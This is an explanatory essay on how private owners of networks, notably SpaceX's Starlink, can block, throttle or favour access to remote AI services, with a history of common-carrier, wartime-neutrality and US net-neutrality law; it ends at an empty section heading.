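# Private control of connectivity as a chokepoint on who can use AI

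## How a connection gives its owner power over access to AI

Most people who use an advanced AI system reach it through a network, which carries requests from their phone or laptop to a model in a data centre, often in another country, and carries the answers back. AI that people reach this way is called *remote AI*, and it works only while every part of the route does. Private firms own most of that route. A *network owner* is any firm that owns or runs part of it, such as a satellite system, a telephone network or an undersea cable.

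A *chokepoint* is a part of the route that users cannot easily go around, so its owner can exclude them. A satellite operator has this power over a ship, a remote clinic or an army unit with a single satellite terminal. A cable company usually lacks it over a household in a large city, which can switch to one of several mobile networks. The owner's power is greatest where it can make a *unilateral decision*, meaning a restriction it can impose without the consent of the customer, a court or a regulator.

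### The path of a request

When a farmer asks a chatbot about a crop disease, the farmer's phone looks up the numeric address for the chatbot's name, encrypts the question and splits it into packets, each labelled with that address. The packets first enter the *access network*, which connects homes, phones and vehicles to the rest of the internet and belongs to a telephone, cable, mobile or satellite company. They then pass to a *backbone*, a long-distance fibre network run by a wholesale carrier such as Cogent or Arelion. If the data centre is overseas, they also travel through undersea cables. Consortia of telephone companies own many of these cables, and Google and Meta own some outright.

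Before packets reach the AI company, they usually pass through an *edge network*, a set of servers in many cities that receive traffic for a website, block attacks and pass on the rest. Cloudflare and Akamai sell this service, and the biggest cloud companies run their own edge networks. The packets then go to a data centre, which the AI company may own or rent. *A Day in the Life of a Prompt*, a white paper from the network equipment maker Cisco, lists the steps inside: gateways apply the company's policies and choose where to send the request, ordinary processors split the text into the small units that models work on, graphics chips compute the answer, and the system streams it back piece by piece.

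Networks at the ends of the route can shut somebody out much more easily than those in the middle. A single backbone carrier can rarely isolate anyone, because routers look for another path when one backbone drops out. The exception is a country that depends on one cable. A user with one subscription can reach the AI service only through that access network. Everyone has to reach the AI company's servers through the edge network, which the company chose and most users could not name.

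With satellite internet, very few companies control the user's end of the connection. New America's *Starlink and Sovereignty* (2023) explained that low-orbit satellites need only a small transmitter on the ground, about the size of a laptop. SpaceX, the rocket company that runs the commercial satellite internet service Starlink, designs that transmitter, launches the satellites and operates the network between them. A government can still ban the service on its own territory, and New America noted that many did.

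### What an owner can do

The simplest way for a connection's owner to block access is to refuse or close a customer's account. An edge network's customer is the AI company, so closing that one account can cut off all of a chatbot's users until the company finds another supplier.

A satellite operator can control access more precisely, because a terminal has to identify itself and the operator has to know roughly where it is before they can connect. The operator can disable one terminal and leave the one next door working. It can use *geofencing*, which switches service on or off according to the terminal's location, for instance on only one side of a border. It can also set a *speed cap*, a limit on how fast the terminal can physically move before it loses its connection. A cap of 100 kilometres an hour would cut off a light aircraft but not a farmhouse or a tractor.

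These tools all work regardless of what the customer is doing online, so someone who loses a terminal loses AI along with e-mail, maps and online banking. To act against AI in particular, or to favor one AI service over another, the owner has to sort the traffic. It can block an AI company's service by discarding every packet bound for the company's addresses or by making the address lookup fail. It can also slow chosen traffic down, which is called throttling and can have serious effects. In October 2026 Ukraine reported throttling on Starshield, the military-grade service that SpaceX runs over the same satellites. According to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*, the throttling made drones stop in mid-flight and fall.

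An owner can also favour a service without interfering with its rivals, for example by *zero-rating* it, which means not counting its use against a customer's data allowance. Customers can still reach other chatbots, but using them costs more. How much this matters depends on the price of data. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, puts the median price of a basic mobile data package at 1.2 per cent of national income per head worldwide and 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries. Zero-rating a chatbot therefore gives customers in those countries a much stronger reason to choose it.

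Users can get around blocking more easily than the owner's other methods of control. A virtual private network encrypts their traffic and sends it through an intermediary, so the carrier can see only the intermediary's address. The owner can then find and block intermediaries too, though users may switch to new ones. Such workarounds cannot restore service to a terminal that the operator has disabled.

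### What encryption hides

A carrier has to recognise an AI service before it can block or favour it. Chatbots encrypt their traffic, so a carrier usually cannot read the prompt or the answer, but it can often tell which service the customer is using. The destination address is unencrypted because routers need it to deliver the packets. At the start of most encrypted connections, the device also sends the server's name unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication. A newer technique encrypts this field too, but the size, timing and direction of the packets can still reveal which app is in use.

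Ordinary network measurements can show which AI services people use and how much data each one sends and receives. *Peeling Back the Layers*, a Princeton thesis (Kitsul, 2026), reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude climbed from 73rd to 20th among services on the university's campus network in nine months, by volume of outbound traffic. Producing such a ranking requires no access to anybody's conversations. Ericsson (2025), which makes equipment for mobile networks, found that the design tool Canva accounted for 25 per cent of AI traffic, second to OpenAI's ChatGPT, while Google's Gemini accounted for 7 per cent. It also found that DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot sent and received roughly equal amounts of data, while 99 per cent of the data for Invideo AI, which generates video, flowed towards the user.

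An access provider could technically block ChatGPT and let Gemini through, but it could not block only the questions on one subject, because it cannot read them. An edge network often could, because it generally decrypts the traffic to inspect it for attacks, then encrypts it again for the last leg to the AI company.

### Remote AI and onboard AI

The alternative is *onboard AI*, which runs on the user's own device, vehicle or drone and can work without a connection. Openly released models make this possible for ordinary users. The developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and anyone can download them and run the model for as long as they have suitable hardware and electricity. A network owner could obstruct the download but not the model's use afterward, and people can also share the file on a memory stick.

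Someone who loses their connection but has a local model has to use a weaker AI system. A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in half a byte, makes a 4-gigabyte file and fits on a good laptop. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, and the leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves, so people can use those only over a connection. How much the difference matters depends on the task, and a local model may translate a letter nearly as well. Many products handle easy requests on the device and send hard ones to a data centre. When the connection fails, these products get worse in ways the user may not notice at once.

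Remote uses themselves differ enormously in what they ask of a network. A text exchange with a chatbot takes about as much data as an ordinary instant-messaging conversation, according to Maxnet, a Ukrainian internet provider. To put numbers on the comparison, assume 20 kilobytes for a question and its answer, overheads included, and 1 megabit per second for a modest live video feed. Both are round figures chosen for illustration. The feed then uses 450 megabytes an hour, as much as 22,500 text exchanges. ITU found that the average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 gigabytes in high-income ones. On the assumed rates, the smaller amount would pay for 170,000 text exchanges or for seven and a half hours of video. (It would not quite pay for downloading the 4-gigabyte model.)

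Because of this gap, throttling can make some uses of AI impractical while only slowing others. If an owner cuts a connection to 100 kilobits per second, the text exchange takes 1.6 seconds to transmit and the chatbot seems a little slow. The video feed needs ten times that capacity, so an AI system in a data centre that has to watch a live scene stops being useful. A camera that feeds remote AI also uploads nearly all its data, and uploads tend to be slower than downloads on consumer connections even without throttling.

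### Why a second link may not help

Engineers deal with unreliable links by installing two. Suppose each link works 99 per cent of the time and the two fail independently. A single link is then down for 1 per cent of the year, about 88 hours. With a second subscription, both links are down together for only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose one firm sells both links, and let *d* be the share of the time during which that firm refuses to serve this customer. A refusal takes out both links at once, so the customer has no service for a share of the time equal to

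*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.0001.

If *d* is 1 per cent, this comes to 1.01 per cent, or about 88 hours a year, nearly all of it due to the owner's refusal. The second link protects against faults but not against the owner's decision, and adding more links would not change this, because they shrink only the second term. If *d* is 100 per cent, the customer is offline no matter how many terminals they own.

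Buying the second link from a different firm reduces the time that both links are unavailable. If that firm also refuses the customer 1 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, each link is unavailable 1.99 per cent of the time from faults and refusals together. Both are unavailable at once about 0.04 per cent of the time, or some three and a half hours a year. Separate equipment is therefore enough for redundancy against faults, but redundancy against refusals requires separate owners.

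It is unsafe to assume that connection owners refuse service independently of each other. Two owners under the same government order or sanctions law may well refuse the same customer on the same day. Refusals also cluster in disputes and wars, when the customer is likely to need the link most, and they last until somebody relents. An annual average of 1 per cent could mean three and a half days without service in the middle of a battle.

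It can also be hard to tell who owns a connection. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes a separate group of about 650 satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, in partnership with local mobile operators. At the end of March 2026, they served about 7.4 million devices a month across about 30 countries. A customer with a Starlink dish and a mobile plan from the national phone company would reasonably count two suppliers, but where there is no mast and the phone falls back on the satellites, both connections depend on SpaceX.

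IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Starlink doubles subscriber base* names Amazon Leo and Eutelsat's OneWeb as Starlink's main low-orbit competitors, with Hughesnet and Viasat offering older services that mostly use high orbits and respond more slowly. A second dish from one of these companies gives real but incomplete protection against a refusal by SpaceX, because a rival may need SpaceX's rockets to launch its satellites. SpaceX reports launching more than 80 per cent of the mass put into orbit worldwide each year since 2023.

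### Who is online, and through whom

The ITU estimates that about 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion do not. The share online is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. Private owners' refusal to connect people explains very little of why people are offline. Some 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least 21 per cent of the world's population has a signal but is offline, mostly for reasons such as cost or the lack of a device or skills. Network owners' decisions about individual users affect people who are already connected, or who could be if the owner allowed it, but they are not yet what keeps people who have a signal but are offline from using AI.

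Starlink's share of that connected population is small but growing quickly. SpaceX reported about 10.3 million subscribers across 164 countries, territories and other markets at 31 March 2026, on a network of roughly 9,600 satellites. By 30 September, Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers (Keith, 2026, *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*), about a third more than six months earlier, and 11,100 satellites (Telecompaper, *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*).

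The company counts service lines rather than people, and it leaves out customers who negotiated their contracts directly with Starlink's sales team. The count therefore misses many large organisations, as well as the other people who share a household's dish. Even if each line served four people, Starlink would reach about 54 million, which is under 1 per cent of those online. Fortune (2026) quoted Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, telling analysts in August that it was "not out of the question" that Starlink would one day deliver most of the world's internet. For now, Starlink's power as a chokepoint is strong at sea, in remote country and near front lines, but weak in any city with fibre.

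SpaceX also has an interest in which AI people use. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, whose Grok models compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. SpaceX reported that in the first quarter of 2026 its connectivity business made an operating profit of $1.19 billion while its AI business lost $2.47 billion. It expects to begin launching satellites that run AI models in orbit as early as 2028, with Starlink carrying the answers down to users. If that works, SpaceX will own the model, the data centre and the access network for some of its customers. The firm would gain from favouring Grok on Starlink, though none of this is evidence that it has done so. Musk stood to hold about 82.4 per cent of the shareholders' votes after the share sale, enough to decide the election of every director.

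## The duty to serve everyone, from the telegraph to the Communications Act of 1934

English and American law have long required some businesses, called *common carriers*, to serve all comers on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Railways had this duty in the nineteenth century, and judges and legislatures extended it to the telegraph and then the telephone. The duty probably does not cover satellite internet, which the separate law on neutral telegraph cables in wartime covers only awkwardly.

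### Inns, grain and telegrams

By about 1700 an English innkeeper with a free room could not lawfully turn away a traveller who was ready to pay. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701) Chief Justice Holt argued that a blacksmith likewise had to shoe a passing traveller's horse, because he had opened his trade to the public. Such rules also had a practical justification, since the traveller might find no other inn or forge for miles. The two reasons usually support the same result, but they can lead to different results when the owner of a chokepoint has never offered to serve everyone. In those cases American law came to rely mostly on whether the owner had made such an offer.

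In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld a state cap on the prices charged by Chicago's grain elevators (tall warehouses for storing grain). The decision rested on the owners' control of the grain trade. Much of the Midwest's harvest passed through fourteen elevators on its way east, and the nine firms that ran them agreed their prices with one another each year. Two of the owners, Munn and Scott, objected that the cap deprived them of property without due process of law. In ruling against them, Chief Justice Waite borrowed a principle from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, that private property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Although the case was about prices, its lasting effect was to let legislatures impose obligations on such businesses.

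New York's 1848 telegraph law required companies to accept messages from any individual and from rival lines, and to send them impartially. Courts reached a similar rule on their own. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), a wool dealer sued after one wrong letter in a coded telegram cost him about $20,000. The Supreme Court ruled that telegraph companies were not as strictly liable for mistakes as railways were for lost freight, but that they had to serve all customers alike.

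### When the carrier competes with its customer

Railways first raised the problem that now arises when a network owner has its own AI to sell. Express companies such as Adams carried cash and urgent parcels on passenger trains, with a messenger to guard them. By around 1880 several railways wanted to end these arrangements and control the business themselves. In 1882, in *Dinsmore, President, Etc., v. Missouri, Kansas & Texas Ry. Co*, a suit by the president of Adams, a federal court held that railways had to let express companies onto their lines, find them suitable cars and leave their packages unopened.

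The US Supreme Court reversed that result in the *Express Cases* (1886). The court held that a railway owed the public reasonable express service but, without a statute, did not have to give every independent express company equal facilities on its passenger trains. Waite, who again wrote the opinion, noted that passenger trains had limited space and that express companies had always travelled under contracts. He thought any change should come from legislators.

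An access provider could use this reasoning to argue that it owes its customers a decent AI service, then supply its own and refuse to carry ChatGPT. But Adams wanted floor space on fast trains and a place for its messenger, whereas a chatbot's packets travel like everybody else's. A closer comparison is a Delaware dispute of 1891, in which the only telephone exchange in Wilmington would give a telegraph company a telephone only if the company did not use it for telegrams. The exchange had set no such condition for the company's rival, Western Union, and the court ordered it to supply the telephone on equal terms. A chatbot that needs only ordinary delivery is in roughly the same position as that telegraph company, but an AI company that wants its servers inside the carrier's buildings, or guaranteed speed for live video, is asking for something more like Adams's space on the train.

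### Two acts of Congress

The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 made interstate telegraph, telephone and cable companies, wired or wireless, common carriers under the railway law of 1887. They had to charge just and reasonable rates and could not give anyone an undue preference. They could still charge different prices for different classes of message, such as day, night, press and government telegrams. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a railway regulator, was responsible for enforcing these rules but spent little effort on telephones.

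The Communications Act of 1934 moved the job to a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and spelled out the duties. Section 201, as it stands in the US Code, requires a common carrier in interstate or foreign communication to furnish service "upon reasonable request" and to keep its charges and practices just and reasonable. The FCC can also order it to connect its lines with another carrier's. Section 202 prohibits unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers, and any undue preference for a person, a class of persons or a place. The court in the *Express Cases* had found no statute of this kind. Under the Act, a common carrier that slowed ChatGPT to push its own chatbot would have to explain to the FCC why the difference was reasonable.

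Section 214 applies before the carrier acts. A carrier needs an FCC certificate before it builds or acquires a line. Since 1943 it has also needed one before it discontinues, reduces or impairs service to a community or part of a community, though the FCC can authorise temporary or emergency cuts more quickly. By contrast, a customer refused service in breach of section 201 or 202 has to complain to the FCC or sue for damages afterwards, under the part of the US Code titled *Common Carrier Regulation*. Damages awarded two years later may be of little use to a customer who needed service during an election or a battle.

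So only section 214 comes close to preventing a unilateral decision in advance, and it protects communities rather than individuals. If Starlink were a common carrier under the Act, SpaceX would need permission to geofence a whole American county out of its service, but it could disable a single clinic's terminal without permission and defend the decision afterward.

The Act is also limited to communications that start or end in the United States. It would seem to cover a prompt sent from Kharkiv to a data centre in Virginia, but not a video feed sent from a Ukrainian drone through a ground station in Europe to a pilot thirty kilometres from the drone.

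### Who counts as a common carrier

The Act's definition of a common carrier is circular, covering anyone engaged as a common carrier for hire, so the working test comes from *NARUC v. FCC* (1976). In that case, an association of state utility regulators challenged the FCC for letting operators of dispatch radio, which taxi firms and repair crews used, run as private businesses. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the FCC. Under its test, an operator is a common carrier if the law compels it to serve everyone indiscriminately, or if the nature of its business gives reason to expect that it will offer to do so. An operator can specialise and still qualify if it accepts all customers within its speciality. One that decides case by case whether to deal with a customer, and on what terms, is a private carrier. In a second case that year between the same parties, the court added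 that a common carrier's customers must be able to transmit messages of their own choosing.

The test is nearly circular for refusals, because a company that turns customers away whenever it likes can cite this as evidence that it never took on a duty to serve everyone. The company's size and the lack of alternatives do not settle the matter either, so a satellite operator could be the only connection for a thousand miles and still be a private carrier.

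Starlink's household service looks like common carriage on this test, since SpaceX offers standard plans to almost anyone in a covered area and customers send what they choose. Its military service, Starshield, and the contracts it negotiates with large organisations look much more like private carriage. But American law does not currently class internet access as common carriage, so the test is not applied to the household service.

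SpaceX's licences do not impose a duty to serve everyone. SpaceX (2019) asked the FCC for a blanket licence covering up to 1,000,000 fixed earth stations (customers' dishes), and the FCC granted it in March 2020 for fifteen years. The licence is for Fixed Satellite Service, a category that describes how the radio link works and does not determine whether the holder must serve everyone. Since the 1990s, the FCC has let companies in this category choose whether to operate as common carriers.

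The satellites need separate authorisation. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2019) let SpaceX fly many of its first 4,425 satellites lower than planned, and Pietsch's *SpaceX Gets FCC Authorization to Advance Starlink System* (2026) reported that the agency approved another 7,500 second-generation satellites in January 2026. Grünfeld's *NewSpace* (2022), a survey of national space laws, found that countries generally license the launch, operation and return of a satellite with safety in mind, and give little weight to who its customers will be.

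### Neutral cables in wartime

The problem of private network owners taking sides in a war arose long before satellites. During its war with Spain in 1898, the United States restricted the foreign cables that landed on its shores. It accepted a fairly lenient reading of its order by the British and French companies that owned the cables, and did not force them to refuse all Spanish messages.

Nine years later, governments agreed on rules for neutral countries in Hague Convention V, which the United States ratified in 1909 and which took effect in January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons in War on Land* (1907). Under Article 8, in the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a neutral state does not have to stop the warring parties from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless apparatus, whether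 the state or a private company owns them. Under Article 9, if the state does restrict their use, it must apply the restriction impartially to both sides and ensure that private owners do the same.

Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a satellite network. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its law-of-war manual, supports a broad reading, on the ground that old rules often apply to new technology because their drafters did not tie them to particular devices. Tara Brown, a British officer teaching at the US Naval War College, applied that approach to Starlink in *The Risk of Commercial Actors in Outer Space* (2022), published by West Point's Lieber Institute. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg argued more narrowly in *Neutrality and Outer Space* that neutrality law depends on territory, so it does not apply in orbit but applies fully to equipment on neutral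 soil. Grünfeld similarly distinguished a satellite that needs a ground station in a neutral country from one that needs only a terminal in the country at war. Starlink could fit either description, depending on where its signals come down.

If the convention does apply, the difficulty is its impartiality condition. Timothy Goines, Jeff Biller and Jeremy Grunert, in the Lieber Institute's *The Russia-Ukraine War and the Space Domain* (2022), pointed out that sanctions would probably keep Russia off Starlink, so serving Ukraine alone could put the United States in breach. Wang (2023), in *The complex neutrality of commercial space actors in armed conflict*, also held that a state restricting one side's access to space services must restrict the other's impartially. Brown concluded that there was no breach because article 8 exempts telecommunications, but that argument does not address article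 9, and Goines and colleagues have the stronger case on the text.

Brown's other argument is stronger. It relies on *qualified neutrality*, the doctrine that a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression. If the doctrine holds, the United States could let SpaceX serve Ukraine and refuse Russia. The US Defense Department accepts the doctrine, but some scholars doubt how broadly it applies, and Russia's veto in the UN Security Council blocked a formal finding of aggression that would have strengthened the case for it.

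These writers were mostly asking whether SpaceX had helped Ukraine too much. Article 9 offers little to a user who loses service, because it requires equal treatment but does not require anyone to provide service. A neutral state or a company in its territory could switch off a satellite network for both armies and comply fully, even if only one army relied on it. If SpaceX restricted Ukraine alone, the convention would oblige the US government to step in. But Ukraine would have to bring a complaint against the United States, its main supplier of arms at the time, because it could not use the convention against SpaceX itself. The space lawyer Melissa de Zwart made the general point in Cosmos' *Elon Musk’s satellites buck convention* that international law binds states and not firms.

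### Whose act is a private satellite's?

Under article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted no private activity in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow it.

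Grünfeld set out two ways of reading it. On the narrower reading, a state answers only for its own failure to license and supervise, and a company's conduct counts as the state's only if the state directed or adopted it. On the broader reading, which Grünfeld found more popular among scholars, everything a private company does in space automatically counts as the act of its state. Brown accepts that Starlink's conduct can be attributed to the United States but argues that this does not make the country a party to the war, which would require a much closer link to particular military operations.

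By contrast, Gerałt (2024), in *Starlink's Provision of Telecommunication Services During the Time of Armed Conflict*, argued against attributing Starlink's conduct to the United States, because no public evidence showed that the US government had directed or adopted it. Gerałt compared the service to Microsoft's continued licensing of software to Ukraine. On this view, the drafters wrote article VI mainly to make companies comply with the space treaty itself. Niiles (2026), in *Dual-Use Satellites and the Law of Armed Conflict*, considered a case in which attribution does hold. If State B's army uses a satellite that State A licensed, State C may lawfully target the satellite, while State A remains legally responsible for the satellite's activities.

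Neither reading gives a customer a right to service. If a satellite company cuts off an army and the law attributes that act to the United States, the army's government still has to show that the United States owed it the connection under a contract, a promise or article 9 of the Hague Convention. *What Iran’s Starlink Shutdown and Ukraine’s Drone War Reveal* (2026) noted that the Outer Space Treaty does not address the denial of satellite service in a conflict.

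### The powers governments keep

Article 33 of the ITU's constitution resembles a universal duty to serve, but articles 34 and 35 allow broad exceptions. Under article 33, member states recognise the public's right to use the international telecommunication service, with the same services, charges and safeguards for all users in each category. However, a state may stop any private telegram, or cut off any other private communication, that it considers dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. It may also suspend international service entirely if it immediately notifies the other members.

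These exceptions date back at least to the St Petersburg Telegraph Convention of 1875. In the 1900s, British officials wrote, in a paper now in the Public Record Office, that nobody had ever questioned a state's right to censor telegrams crossing its borders. The obligations, like the exceptions, apply to governments. The ITU's radio sector, which coordinates satellite frequencies, deals with categories of service and cannot target a single company, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global fight over who governs communications satellites heats up*. Iran has been pushing for stronger enforcement by the radio sector.

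Section 606 of the Communications Act could override an American satellite operator more directly than any other rule. When the United States is at war, the president can order carriers to give priority to messages essential to national defence. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or a national emergency, or in order to preserve American neutrality, the president can also close radio stations or hand them to a government department, with compensation for the owners. Unlike sections 201 and 202, this power over radio does not depend on common-carrier status, so it would apply to SpaceX's ground stations in the United States and arguably to the satellites that the FCC licenses. A president could use it to keep a connection open or shut one down against the owner's wishes. Neither a foreign government nor a customer can require the president to use it.

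## Net neutrality and its defeat in the United States, 2003 to 2025

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or favour lawful traffic according to its source or content. In the United States, the rule came to depend on whether internet providers are common carriers. Their official status changed four times between 2015 and 2025, and the final decision was that they are not. California and the European Union have neutrality laws that do not depend on that status. All of these laws govern how a provider treats traffic on a working connection, so they offer little protection to a customer whose provider cuts off the connection.

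### Wu's paper and the two kinds of service

The law professor Tim Wu presented *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003) at a conference in Colorado that February. This was probably the first use of the term, according to *Net Neutrality*, a timeline from the Benton Institute, an American broadband policy group. Wu found that many of the big cable and telephone companies' contracts barred customers from running a server at home. He feared that network owners would follow such short-term interests and keep better products from reaching users. He argued that a neutrality rule would preserve "a Darwinian competition among every conceivable use of the Internet" while letting operators protect their own networks from harm.

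A common carrier owes its duty to its customers. Wu also wanted to protect application developers, who usually have no contract with the user's access provider. Nearly every network that carries ChatGPT does so without a contract with OpenAI.

Congress had not written a neutrality rule, so the FCC had to find authority for one in the Communications Act, which Congress had amended in 1996. Under the amended Act, a *telecommunications service* sells the public the transmission of information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An *information service* offers a capability for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information by means of telecommunications. Only providers of telecommunications services are common carriers. Telephone service clearly belongs in the first category and ChatGPT in the second, but internet access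 could be either, because the provider carries packets unaltered while customers buy the service to reach stored information.

In the 1990s most households dialled in over a telephone line and got internet access from a separate firm, so the FCC could put each company in its own category. In 1998 it classed DSL, a faster connection over the same phone lines, as telecommunications. Cable companies sold the line and the access together, and in 2002 the FCC classed the whole package as an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Brand X* (2005) under the *Chevron* doctrine, which had courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The ruling implied that the FCC could have classed cable internet as telecommunications instead.

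### From Madison River to the 2015 order

In early 2005 Madison River, a rural telephone company based in North Carolina, blocked the internet calling service Vonage, which competed with its phone business. DSL was still classified as a telecommunications service, so the FCC could invoke a carrier's duty to keep its practices just and reasonable. Madison River settled within weeks, paying $15,000 and agreeing to stop. That August the FCC reclassified DSL as an information service too, giving up the authority it had used against Madison River. It adopted neutrality principles at about the same time, but Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* describes them as voluntary guidelines.

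The FCC first tried to enforce those guidelines against Comcast, the largest cable company. In 2007 Comcast's customers noticed that uploads through BitTorrent, a program for sharing large files, kept failing. That October the Associated Press tried to share a copy of the Bible and confirmed that Comcast's equipment was sending each computer a forged message, apparently from the other, to end the connection. Comcast said it was managing congestion. The FCC ordered it to stop in 2008, but in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the order because the FCC could not identify a statute that gave it this power over an information service.

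The FCC next wrote binding rules while still classifying broadband as an information service. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the agency had some authority over broadband and sound reasons to fear discrimination by providers. But it struck down the bans on blocking and unreasonable discrimination because they treated providers as common carriers by requiring them to carry everybody's traffic, which the Communications Act does not allow for information services. The court left only the duty to disclose network practices in place.

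In 2015, after some four million public comments, the FCC took the one route left to it and classified internet access as a telecommunications service. It banned blocking, throttling and paid fast lanes but waived most other common-carrier obligations, including advance regulation of prices. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *USTelecom v. FCC* (2016), deferring to the agency under *Chevron*.

After the change of president in 2017, a new FCC majority voted to move internet access back to the information category, and the rules lapsed in June 2018. The D.C. Circuit deferred to that reading as well. Ajit Pai, the chairman who led the repeal, had expected this. In the Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai Statement on DC Circuit Title II Rehearing Decision*, he read the judges who defended the 2015 order as confirming his power to undo it. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed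 out in *Corrosive Legal Uncertainty Remains After DC Circuit's Rehearing Denial* that a later commission could restore the rules just as easily, and one did in April 2024.

### The ruling of 2 January 2025

Two months after that vote, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so courts now had to find the best reading of a statute themselves. Industry groups challenged the new order in several courts, and a judicial panel assigned the cases to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. That court set the order aside in *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* (2025).

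Judge Griffin's opinion for the court relied on the words "offering of a capability" in the definition of an information service. On his reading, a provider meets the definition if it lets customers retrieve what others have stored, as a connection to Netflix or Google does, even if the provider stores and processes nothing itself. *Brand X* did not prevent this reading, because after *Loper Bright* it protected only the 2002 decision about cable that the justices had approved. The court also found that mobile broadband failed a separate test for common carriage, which depends on a link to "the public switched network", a phrase it took to mean the ten-digit telephone system.

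The FCC objected that this logic would make the telephone an information service too, since callers get information from each other. The court answered that "information" in the statute means knowledge recorded in some form, like data on a computer, while a phone line only transmits what a speaker creates. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because someone who calls a recorded weather forecast retrieves stored information over an ordinary phone line, and the phone company's role is much the same as an internet provider's when the caller looks up the forecast online. History supported the court, though. At an earlier stage of the case, Chief Judge Sutton had noted that the FCC had treated broadband providers as common carriers for only three of the previous twenty-eight years.

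Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concluded that the FCC would generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acted. A new majority at the agency cannot simply reclassify broadband again, as it could under *Chevron*. SpaceX began selling Starlink in 2020, after the repeal, and the Sixth Circuit suspended the 2024 order before it took effect, so Starlink's household service has never operated under federal neutrality rules.

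### Selling an edited internet

A neutrality rule may also exempt providers that openly restrict or favor traffic. In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case against the 2015 order, *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017). Judge Srinivasan, joined by Judge Tatel, wrote that the order bound only providers that presented themselves as neutral routes to whatever their customers chose. It would not cover a provider that made plain it was selling a filtered service. Alamo Broadband, a small Texas provider, had given the example of a service limited to family-friendly websites. Srinivasan extended the point to providers that slowed applications of their choosing or ran fast lanes for their own profit. The disclosure would have to be conspicuous, and a line buried in the service plan would not be enough.

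On this view, a provider could advertise "internet access with our own assistant" and block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini without breaking any neutrality rule. One commentator wrote in the Benton Institute's *Can ISPs simply opt out of net neutrality?* that the two judges had turned the order into a "hyper-transparency rule".

Judge Kavanaugh, who dissented and has since joined the Supreme Court, doubted that a provider could avoid the order by openly advertising a filtered service, because the order covered any service that "provides the capability" to reach all or substantially all of the internet. A plan that blocked three chatbots would still reach substantially all of the internet, so the order would bind its provider even if the provider advertised the blocking honestly. Kavanaugh seems to have the stronger argument on the wording, although Srinivasan could cite the FCC's own account of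 its order.

Srinivasan expected providers not to use this exemption. Customers might refuse a filtered service, and a provider that filtered might lose the legal protection from copyright claims that pure conduits have. No provider had told the court that it wanted to offer such a service. His point about customers is weaker for AI than for websites in general. Few households would pay for a connection without Netflix, but a cheap plan with a free assistant and no other chatbots might sell well to people who use a chatbot twice a week. Customers with only one available provider cannot realistically refuse.

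### The case against neutrality rules

Many opponents thought the rules would discourage investment in networks. In *When Discrimination Is Good* (2006), Fulmer argued that cable and telephone companies would not expand capacity unless they could charge the internet video firms that would use it to compete with their own video services.

Christopher Yoo, another law professor, disputed the idea that neutrality helps competition. Yoo (2004) argued that if every network has to treat traffic identically, networks can compete only on price and size, which favours the biggest. Without that rule, a smaller network might survive by specialising, for instance in traffic that cannot tolerate delay. The Benton Institute's *The damaging effects of a flawed Internet creation myth* made the related criticism that Wu had confused price discrimination with selling different products. A guaranteed fast lane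 for live voice or video is a better product than ordinary delivery, and somebody has to pay for it. This argument has some force for AI. A one-second delay makes a spoken conversation with a remote model unpleasant and may make a remotely guided vehicle unsafe, but it does no harm to a typed question.

The other objections were legal. Kavanaugh and Judge Brown argued that a rule of such importance needed clear permission from Congress, which had declared a policy of leaving the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Srinivasan replied that *Brand X* had already recognised the FCC's power to decide how to classify broadband. Kavanaugh also argued that the First Amendment protects internet providers as it protects cable operators, who exercise editorial judgment when they choose channels. He saw no meaningful difference between choosing whether to carry the ESPN channel and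 choosing whether to carry ESPN's website. In his view, the government could override a provider's choice only if the provider had market power in the local area, which the FCC had not tried to show. Srinivasan replied that a provider that promises unfiltered access has no constitutional right to break that promise.

Kavanaugh's test would give a fairly sensible result for chokepoints. It would let a cable company with five rivals in its city choose what content to carry, but would allow neutrality rules for the only satellite company serving a remote island.

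### What the measurements show

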